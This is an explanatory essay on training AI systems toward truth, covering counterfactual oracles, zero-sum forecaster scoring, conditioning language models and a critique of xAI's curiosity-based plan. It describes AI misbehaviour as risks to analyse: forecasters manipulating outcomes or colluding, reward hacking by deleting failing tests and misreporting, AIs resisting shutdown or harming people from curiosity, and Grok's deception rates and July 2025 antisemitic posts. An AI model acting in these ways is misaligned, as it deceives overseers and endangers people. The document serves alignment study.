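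Rubi and Johannes add that an AI can answer a question about an imaginary world while still caring about the real one. For example, a person asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter may choose the answer that will most impress his friends. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it ignores the consequences of its answers.

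Rare erasures also make learning slow. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the worry that an oracle might print a dangerous message by accident before it has learned anything, while its answers are still more or less random. Another participant in the discussion thought the chance of this was infinitesimal, which seems right for a long and carefully crafted message. Another worry was that the zeros from unerased episodes would mislead the learning algorithm, but developers could avoid that by not updating the system after those episodes.

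### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose each answer from a list that its operators have drawn up and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". People read every answer, so the oracle still has a stake in the outcome, but it can do very little to affect it.

For example, the operators could list 21 companies and ask whose shares will do best next week. The oracle scores 1 if the company it names comes first and 0 if it comes last, with evenly spaced scores for the ranks in between. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it does best by naming the share that its endorsement would push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

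The oracle's objective must also cover only its present answer, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Several oracles could also collude to produce such a message. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is safe, but some of the 1,024 combinations may not be. If the operators can't score the first half until they have seen the second, both oracles gain from a combination that gets them released. The operators can prevent this by checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before they ask the second. This works only for questions whose parts can be checked separately.

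### Erasing the answer only in a model

Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle uses two models of the world and never erases a real answer. The system learns the first model from observation. Its designers alter a copy to make the second, the planning model, in which people always see a blank screen. The system works out which answer would score best in the planning model, then displays that answer in the real world. Holtman calls this approach counterfactual planning.

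People can now read every answer, but the system has to predict how they would react to a blank screen, and its records lack the examples that random erasures would supply. Holtman suggests instead using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. Someone who asked about rainfall learned nothing about the price of copper, so the copper market's behaviour that week shows roughly what happens without a copper forecast. If this estimate is wrong, though, there are no erased episodes to reveal the mistake. The planning model also doesn't solve the problem of the second oracle, since the imaginary people facing a blank screen may consult one.

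The design also works only if developers can specify which model the system plans in. They could do this for a program with a separate planner, but not for a large neural network that they merely trained to score well.

### One forecaster and two actions

The other approach to performative prediction is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. This gives the forecaster a reason to lie about actions that nobody will take. In the earlier example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, the better of two actions succeeds half the time and the worse one a quarter of the time. If the forecaster gives the better action only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker chooses the worse one, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score rises from −0.693 to −0.562.

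Othman and Sandholm proved that all symmetric scoring rules have this problem, not just the logarithmic rule. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to say which outcomes are good. If a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the most promising action, no symmetric rule guarantees that this person ends up with the best action.

In Hudson's medical example, 90% of a certain type of intensive care patient will die without extra care, and 20% will die with it. A 90% death rate is easier to predict than a 20% one, with an expected logarithmic score of −0.325 against −0.500. The forecaster therefore scores best by claiming that more than 90% would die with extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody finds out that the claim was false.

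Two ways around the problem already existed. The decision maker can choose partly at random, so that every forecast might be tested, but then she must sometimes take actions she expects to be terrible. Or she can reward the forecaster according to how much she likes the result, but then somebody has to specify her preferences, which an epistemic objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Making forecasters compete

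Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the others. With two, a forecaster's score is

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken, q is the true probability, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The second forecaster receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so the scores always add up to zero. When the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast.

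The table applies this rule to Othman and Sandholm's example. Any forecast it doesn't mention is honest.

| Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Action taken | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Better | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the better action 20% | Honest | Better | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| Gives the worse action 60% | Honest | Worse | −0.253 | +0.253 |
| Gives the better action 20% | Gives the better action 20% | Worse | 0 | 0 |

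A forecaster now gains nothing by steering the decision maker to the more predictable action, because that makes its rival's task easier by the same amount. Making the world less predictable doesn't help either. In the last row, both forecasters lie and the decision maker takes the worse action. This can't last if each is trying to maximize its score, because either could switch to the honest forecast, lead her to take the better action and raise its score by 0.223.

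Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the action she would have chosen had she known all the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are accurate. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules essentially only zero-sum ones achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

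The forecasts for the other actions needn't be accurate, though the rival can exploit a large enough error. If the decision maker needs those forecasts to be accurate, she can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable. The forecasters then have to be honest about every acceptable action, and she never has to risk a catastrophic one.

The same rule helps less with a single published forecast. An AI that announced that a bank run was certain would score slightly worse than a rival that saw the announcement and gave the true probability. But the AI would have no preference between fixed points, the forecasts that are accurate once published, including those where the bank fails.

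### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose forecaster B knows nothing and gives every action a 50% chance, and the decision maker averages the two forecasts. B's expected score before the subtraction is −0.693 whichever action the decision maker takes, so it no longer cancels A's gain from an easier task. If A is honest, its expected score is 0. If A instead reports 20% for the better action, the averages are 35% for that action and 37.5% for the worse one. The decision maker then takes the worse action, and A's expected score rises to 0.131.

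In a forum post about the work, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that any rule can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information. One partial remedy is to use two copies of the same model, since they have the same information. But each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. If it reasoned that the other copy would always make the same forecast, it would expect a score of zero whatever it forecast and have no incentive to be honest.

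Copies also make collusion more likely. Two forecasters that care only about their scores can't both gain by colluding, because the total is always zero. With three or more forecasters and a decision maker who averages their forecasts, Hudson shows that cooperation can even help, since the honest forecasters can jointly gain by exposing a liar. But zero-sum scoring removes only the incentive to manipulate that comes from the score itself. If training has given both copies some other goal, such as getting people to take the worse action, they could lie together without lowering either score, as in the last row of the table.

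The forecasters must also have no influence except through the choice of action. A commenter on Hudson's post imagined a forecaster that bets against the favourite in an election, then bribes the favourite to drop out. The bribe would hurt its rivals more than itself, so the zero-sum rule would reward it. Hudson agreed, and replied that a predictive model can by default only make predictions.

Finally, the actions have to be specific. Someone who asks only which restaurant to go to leaves the forecaster free to influence what she orders. Describing every option in full could produce a very long list, but she can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half contains the best option. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

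### The experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the simulated world described earlier, where training deliberately rewarded a model for influencing the decision maker. The world had eight actions, eight possible outcomes, and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and the decision maker's preferences were also random.

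The first experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of competition. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model, and trained each against the other. Both kinds of competition improved accuracy on the chosen action and across all eight actions, whereas accuracy across the eight fell under ordinary training. The decision maker's benefit also kept growing for longer than under ordinary training, where it levelled off. These differences were statistically significant.

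The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, as expected, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Competition between two different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than either method, though the difference was statistically significant only in the comparison with removing the reward. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters.

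The two slightly different forecasts are some evidence that the method still works when forecasters disagree slightly. Both came from one network, though, so the experiment didn't test forecasters with substantially different knowledge. The models were also far too simple to have hidden goals or to recognise a copy of themselves. Hudson expects to learn little about more goal-directed models from experiments on present-day ones, and so puts more weight on the theorems.

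In the same post, Hudson considers building a forecaster that has beliefs but no goals. It wouldn't value accuracy, so it would need no such incentives. Hudson thought such a forecaster was fine in principle but saw no way to produce one, because any process that selects systems for good behaviour also selects agents that imitate good behaviour. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is a later attempt to solve this problem.

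## Language models as predictors of text and of events

Hudson saw no way to produce a forecaster that has beliefs but no goals. Large language models may be the closest thing that exists, at least after pretraining, the first stage of their training. Developers split a huge fixed collection of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next.

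Pretraining uses an epistemic objective with a strictly proper scoring rule. The model also can't improve its score by influencing events, because people have already written the documents it predicts. Its predictions don't even affect what it has to predict later, because it always continues from the real text and not from its own earlier predictions. It therefore can't make a sentence easier to finish by starting it in a predictable way.

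However, the score measures accuracy about what people write, which can differ from accuracy about the world. Suppose the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" appears in 1,000 training documents, followed by "Yes" in 700 and "No" in 300, although the right answer is no. A model that assigns 70% to "Yes" and 30% to "No" has an average score of −0.61. A model that assigns 50% to each scores −0.69, and one that assigns 99% to the right answer scores much worse, at −3.23. Making the model larger won't help, because a better predictor of this text will only get closer to 70% "Yes".

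A model that wrongly answers "Yes" may still contain the right answer, because it would need that answer to predict an astronaut's memoir, where "No" is much more likely. LawZero's plan for Scientist AI includes separating claims from facts in the training data, so that a model can report the facts directly. Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and write a prompt whose most probable continuation is the text people want.

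### Choosing what the model predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest case for this second approach. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write, the writing ends up on the internet, and developers collect it. A good predictor needs a model of the world the camera films, but it predicts only what the camera would record. In an example from a report by Paul Christiano and others, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, the predictor's output is the same as if the diamond were still there.

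This makes it dangerous to plan with such a predictor directly. Someone who always chose the action predicted to make the cameras show the most happy people might get a world where people only look happy on camera. Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning as a potentially safe way to use a predictor. The model treats a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists and predicts what would follow it. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To predict them, the model has to work out what the researcher would have done during that year.

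The model may draw unexpected conclusions from the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knew little about him might infer that he was going home to his family, but if it knew he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake.

The proposal assumes that the model makes each token the best prediction it can, and never chooses an early token to make later ones easier to predict. This is per-question accuracy, with each token as a question. Hubinger and colleagues say that such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They acknowledge that a language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics, an agent maximising long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They think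 developers have a better chance of instilling prediction than most other goals because prediction is simple. But long-run accuracy is also simple, and developers can't use pretraining scores to tell the two goals apart, because predictions don't affect later text in pretraining.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

A predictor with no goals could still print a dangerous message if a dangerous author would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this potentially fatal, particularly if people don't realise that the model is predicting another AI's output. The counterfactual oracle had a similar problem, since there could be hostile AIs in the world where nobody reads its answer.

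The problem gets worse as people ask for better work. The table applies Bayes' rule to invented numbers to calculate the probability that a document of the requested quality has an AI author.

| Requested document | Share of such documents by AIs | Human documents this good | AI documents this good | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent research | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5% |
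| Exceptional research | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 91% |
| Exceptional research with an early date | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1% |

If an AI author were hostile, it might write a brilliant plan with a hidden flaw, and an accurate predictor would reproduce that flaw.

Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to write prompts that point to authors people trust, such as humans. The last row does this by dating the document to a time before AIs could do research. But they warn that someone could fake or mislabel dates and web addresses, so the 1 in 100,000 has to include AI documents with false dates. People could also ask only for competent work, as in the first row, though they would then lose much of the benefit of a powerful model. When a model reasons in several steps, each step is a prediction of what some reasoner would write, so that reasoner also has to be trustworthy.

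Hubinger and colleagues concluded that conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Since then, AIs have written a growing share of the internet's text, so it is now harder to write a prompt that singles out a human author.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought that some forms of this could still count as conditioning, though they were unsure. The clearest case is training that includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If π₀(x) is the pretrained probability of an output x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best-scoring model gives x a probability proportional to

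π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β).

Suppose a grader gives the Great Wall question a reward of 1 for "No" and 0 for "Yes". With β at 0.5, the probability of "No" rises from 30% to 76%. In effect, a good mark serves as evidence about which answer comes next, much as a prompt does.

Now suppose there is also a string of characters that exploits a bug in the grader and earns a reward of 2. The pretrained model would print it one time in a million. Its probability rises to about 0.002% when β is 0.5, 7% when β is 0.1, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.05. As the penalty weakens, the output depends less on what people would have written, and eventually it depends almost entirely on the reward.

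Reinforcement learning also undermines the assumption that predictions are separate. When developers train a model to write software, the reward often comes only when the finished program passes its tests. Training then favours early outputs that help later ones succeed. The 2023 argument therefore describes pretrained models much better than the agents that companies now sell. Some researchers still regard these agents as predictors whose later training mainly changed which character they predict. Even if this is right, that character may plan ahead.

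In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

### AI forecasters against human forecasters

Scoring a model on real events avoids the Great Wall problem, because the score depends on what happens, not on what people say about it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process.

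The best-known comparison with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research group Epoch AI, its questions are taken from prediction markets or generated from databases, and all concern events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Models are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested that they would catch up in late 2026.

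In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could not reject the hypothesis that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters (p = 0.41), nor the same hypothesis for two entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15). It said the results fitted parity better than a clear AI lead, and might change as more questions resolved.

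Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters' results came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another problem is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters had improved on the price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

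People still won a separate contest that Metaculus ran in the spring of 2026. 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions and beat the ten best bots. Overall, the best AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones, but there is no good evidence that they are ahead.

Their skill also varies a lot by subject. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models could predict the effect of each of 269 proposed changes to machine learning programs on the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in results. The share was 94% for classifying toxic comments and 39% for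 identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

That study shows how a forecaster could come to influence the outcomes it predicts in ordinary work. Models that run their own experiments may have to predict which ideas will succeed and also write the code to test them. If developers rewarded accurate predictions, a model that had forecast failure could make its forecast come true by writing bad code. Bansal and colleagues didn't reward accuracy. When two models each implemented the same ideas, 58 of 66 results were nearly the same. They also found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

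### Real outcomes as rewards

Several research groups now train language models directly on forecasting questions and base the reward on the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of an open model, GPT-OSS-120b, on yes-or-no questions about past news events, using five different proper scoring rules. The rules produced different forecasters, although in theory all five reward honesty equally. The version trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at telling events that happened from events that didn't. The version trained with the logarithmic rule had the best logarithmic score, and its stated probabilities came closest to how often events happened.

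*AlphaBet* (2026) uses the negative Brier score as the reward in its main experiments, plus a small bonus for giving answers and using tools in the right format. The agent forecasts the same question on several dates, and training maximises the total reward across them. *AlphaBet* includes a proof that, with a strictly proper rule, a model that maximises this objective also forecasts as well as possible. But a strictly proper rule guarantees this only if forecasts don't affect outcomes. That condition holds for *AlphaBet*'s training questions, which have already resolved. On live questions, maximising the total would create a new incentive to influence outcomes. An early forecast that changed the outcome would lose some accuracy once, but could make every later forecast on that question easier.

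The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that when a model is trained on past events, the questions may appear in its pretraining data, so that it remembers answers instead of forecasting. It also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. A careful argument for a 30% chance gets a poor score whenever the event happens, even if 30% was right.

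Live questions solve the memory problem, and the survey describes FutureWorld, a system that uses them. The model looks up evidence on an open question, makes a forecast, and receives its reward once the question resolves. Training on live questions can also reward the model for influencing the outcome, if its forecast reaches people who react to it. The danger is probably small now, since one bot's forecast won't change how many cars Tesla delivers. It would grow if many people acted on the forecasts, or if the forecaster could also trade, publish or send messages.

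Hudson and Krueger et al. looked for manipulation in small simulated worlds. It is unclear whether anyone has looked for it in language models trained on real questions, and the usual measurements wouldn't reveal it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays past events to test and train forecasting agents, supports evaluation by Brier score, accuracy, calibration and comparison with market prices. A forecaster that made its own predictions come true would score better on the first three. A more useful test would be to tell the model exactly how readers will react to each forecast, as in the bank-run example. An honest model would publish one of the three forecasts that come true, while a model maximising its Brier score would publish 100%.

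### Why varied training might produce reward-seekers

A forecaster trained only on past events could still learn to pursue its score instead of the truth. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

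Training on varied subjects could favor general habits over subject-specific ones. Suppose developers have 1,000 rounds of training. If they use them all on forecasting car sales, the model gets 1,000 rounds to learn habits specific to car sales, such as checking factory closures. If they divide the rounds equally among ten subjects, each subject's specific habits get only 100 rounds, while a general habit, such as working out what the scorer will accept, still gets 1,000. The general habit therefore has more chance to become useful and spread before the specific habits become as useful.

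However, looking up how often similar events happened in the past is also a general habit, and it works for car sales, elections and epidemics. The prediction about variety therefore doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over honest forecasting, and much depends on which of the two gets more reward.

Evidence from existing models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that, as training went on, o3 depended more on what its grader rewarded, but vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Neither model was trained purely to forecast, and a null result in one model can't show that the effect is rare.

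A forecaster trained on past events can earn more reward by giving a dishonest forecast when the recorded outcome is predictably wrong. Suppose an event happens, but whoever resolves the question makes a predictable mistake and records that it didn't. An honest forecast of 95% then has a Brier penalty of 0.90, while a forecast of 5% that anticipated the mistake has a penalty of almost zero. If this happened on 2% of questions, predicting the record would improve the average Brier score by 0.018, which is more than a year's progress at the rate ForecastBench once measured. Training only on past events prevents a forecaster from practising manipulation, but it would still reward predicting these mistakes, because the records of past events contain them too.

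## xAI's plan for a maximally truth-seeking AI

Developers who reward a model for accurate forecasts usually just want good forecasts, but Elon Musk also hopes that an AI devoted to the truth would spare humanity. He started xAI in 2023 with this idea, and the company has kept it. In its current safety framework, xAI (2026) describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

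### Musk's argument

In an online talk in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

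He defended a longer version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. The two versions together amount to this argument:

1. Humans won't control an AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values will decide what happens.
2. Developers can give an AI the goal of understanding the universe.
3. An AI with this goal must seek the truth, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands.
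4. It must also preserve and spread intelligence, because nothing can understand the universe without existing.
5. It will be curious about everything, including where humanity is heading, so it will find a universe with people more interesting than one without them.
6. It will therefore preserve humanity and help it expand.

Musk told Patel that the plan might fail, since "these things are only probabilities" and Grok, xAI's model, might not adhere to the mission, but that trying was still better than not trying. He also seemed less attached to the conclusion than in 2023, saying that it would be good if intelligence of any kind continued, ideally including human intelligence.

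In 2023 Musk gave two reasons for preferring curiosity to moral rules. Someone would have to decide whose morality to program, and an AI that had learned to be good might flip and do the opposite. People call the second worry the Waluigi effect, after a video game character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that there is little evidence of such flips. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he had never seen it start doing so. He added that if flips did happen, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon rocks to people. Alexander was more sympathetic to the worry about whose morality to program, but noted that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal.

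### What understanding requires

The claim that understanding requires accurate beliefs seems right, but an AI can have accurate beliefs without sharing them. A spy, for example, needs to know the truth about many things and lies about most of them.

Musk is also right that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists. He presents this as reassuring, but Bostrom uses the same point to argue that we should expect an AI to protect itself. Like the formal knowledge-seeking agents, an AI that reasoned this way would have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

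The intelligence the AI spreads doesn't have to be human, either. Patel thought that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans were three separate aims. He said that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would certainly emphasise this to it.

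Such an instruction might help if the AI followed it. But it would give the AI a goal besides understanding, so the objective would no longer be purely epistemic. The instruction would be necessary only if curiosity were not enough to protect people.

### What a curious AI would do with people

An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, not only with rocks, which are surely less interesting. Patel asked Musk why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk replied that many copies of one robot add little of interest, and that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots while destroying all the information humanity contains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that the AI could make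 its robots different from one another.

The best part of Musk's reply is the point that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth. Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the solar system's planets, so an AI that could mine the others would gain little by dismantling it and would lose something it could never replace. But the AI would start on Earth, where materials are easiest to reach. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival, which would give it a reason to control them no matter how interesting it found them.

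Being interesting can also be dangerous. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer in order to compare them. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations instead. A defender of Musk could answer that an AI that wanted to know where humanity was heading would avoid interfering, like a naturalist in a reserve. This argument offers less reassurance about individuals than about humanity as a whole, because experiments can reveal causes that observation can't, and an AI could experiment on a million people while leaving more than 99.9% of humanity undisturbed.

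Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest in humans. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but they went back to other experiments once they found out. Suppose an AI learns 100 units of knowledge from its first year of watching human society, and the amount halves each year after that, while it could learn 5 units every year from a telescope built with the same materials. By the sixth year, it learns only about 3 units from human society, so it would learn more from the telescope.

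The best reply is that human society keeps changing. If the AI always learned at least 5 units a year from new art, science and politics, it would never have a reason to replace people with the telescope. Nobody knows whether an AI that could predict most of what people do would keep learning that much from them. Even if it did, humanity's survival would depend on people remaining more instructive than the alternatives.

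Mowshowitz adds that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Whether an AI would act on this depends on how its objective defines understanding, and "understand the universe" could mean either being certain about the future or gaining information. An AI that wanted certainty could benefit from making humanity extinct, while one that wanted information would have less reason to do so, because it would learn very little from an outcome it had already fixed.

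These objections and replies still leave a curious AI with some reason to keep some people alive. But this conclusion is much weaker than Musk's, because the AI would have no reason to keep those people free or healthy unless doing so made them more informative.

### Right about physics, wrong about people

Patel pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics. He argued that they must have been truth-seeking about physics, but nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk replied that people who can't escape a bad system do their physics within it, without necessarily believing in it. He also said he wanted Grok to seek the truth about everything, not only science.

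A truth-seeking AI would reject racial theories and the other falsehoods that regimes have used to justify cruelty, so Musk's reply addresses harm that depends on false beliefs, but not harm that someone does knowingly in pursuit of a goal. As Mowshowitz noticed, Musk's answer awkwardly implies that a physicist who only wants to do physics will build rockets for whoever is in charge. An AI that knew everything might also know what is morally right, but it might not act on that knowledge.

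Patel then asked about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by cheating. For example, a model might delete a test that its program failed and report that the program works. Musk answered that "Reality is the best verifier". A rocket with a design error will blow up, whatever anyone says about it.

Physical tests are harder to fool than human graders, and this part of Musk's case is strong for claims that people can test cheaply and safely. But firing an engine on a test stand shows only whether it works that day, not whether the AI described the design truthfully or whether the design has a hidden fault that will appear later. The results also reach the training program through sensors and software, which a capable system might tamper with. Patel objected that an AI could respect the laws of physics while fooling people about what it had done. Musk replied that humans already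 fool one another all the time. This is true, but people's defences against human liars might not work against a far more capable AI.

Musk also thinks an AI could "go insane and do terrible things" if developers make it say things it doesn't believe. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was, and concluded that it should take them there dead.

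A modest version of this claim is plausible, because a model rewarded for deceiving people about one subject may learn to deceive them about others. But HAL is a poor example. Mowshowitz reads the story as one about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted, and an AI could make that mistake without lying. Even if forcing an AI to lie is dangerous, an AI that never lies could still have dangerous goals.

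### Whether training can install curiosity

Even if curiosity were a safe goal, developers would need a way to give it to an AI, and Alexander doubts that they have one. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in the jungle and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned any of these goals:

- To know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this most completely by emptying the solar system.
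- To learn about things that already exist. It might then stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters.
- To seek out complexity. It might then replace people with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions.

Defining curiosity as information gain would deal with the last case, but only if the AI actually learned to pursue it.

Musk's answer is that engineers need better tools for looking inside an AI's "mind". He compared these tools to debuggers and praised the AI company Anthropic for its work on them. A good enough tool would let engineers trace a mistake, or an attempt to deceive, back to the stage of training that caused it. Such tools would be useful for an AI with any goal, not just curiosity, but nobody has yet shown that they can reliably confirm a very capable model's ultimate goal.

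Alexander accepts that every developer has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. Companies can practise training present-day models to follow orders because customers want obedient models, but few customers need a maximally curious one. An obedient AI would also be easier to correct. Its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI whose only goal was to satisfy its curiosity would not obey the order to stop.

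Musk's best reply is his premise that people can't stay in charge of something a million times more intelligent. If that is right, obedience won't last and the AI's own goal is what matters. But a mistake in installing the goal would then be far more serious, since nobody could correct it afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who responds that people could call for an international ban on building superintelligence. Musk said in 2023 that he would pause its development if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

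### How xAI trains and instructs Grok

xAI has not trained Grok on a purely epistemic objective. According to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), after pretraining, xAI trains the model with examples and reinforcement learning, using rewards from people and automated sources. Another language model rates the severity of any bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and the developers reduce the reward accordingly. Grok therefore learns to avoid whatever the judging model recognises as deception. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, describes reinforcement learning that also covers office work, programming and computer-aided design.

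xAI adds standing instructions, called system prompts, which the model receives along with each conversation. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, they steer it towards honesty and "maximal truth-seeking". This is an instruction about how to answer, and it needn't give the model a lasting goal of understanding the universe.

xAI measures honesty with MASK, a set of questions that give the model a reason to lie. The score is how often the model's answers conflict with the beliefs it states when asked separately. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions and Grok 4.20 on 27%. xAI suggests that the improvement may have come from better instruction-following, in which case Grok's honesty is partly obedience. The company later stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. Under the new scoring, Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67% of the questions and Grok 4.6 on 1.90%, but these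 figures aren't comparable with the older ones.

Other tests gave mixed results. xAI took real conversations and made two versions of each, in which the user held opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are real and that they aren't. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers in 35% of the pairs, barely better than Grok 4's 36%. Grok 4.5 showed bias in 20.4% of cases on a test of whether it favours one side of a contentious issue or gives opinions where it should stay neutral. SpaceXAI found that 84% of Grok 4.5's reports on its own programming work were entirely true, against 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

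xAI also asked Grok 4.20 what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. Its answers expressed wishes to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. These match Musk's premises about survival and curiosity quite closely, but xAI's summary of them doesn't mention preserving humanity. Answers to an imaginary question are weak evidence of a goal, since the model may only be repeating what people have written about AI.

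### The failures of July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). That weekend, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's truth-seeking Grok AI peddles conspiracy theories*, Grok answered a question as if it were Musk and made antisemitic claims about Jewish control of Hollywood. On 8 July, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network, X.

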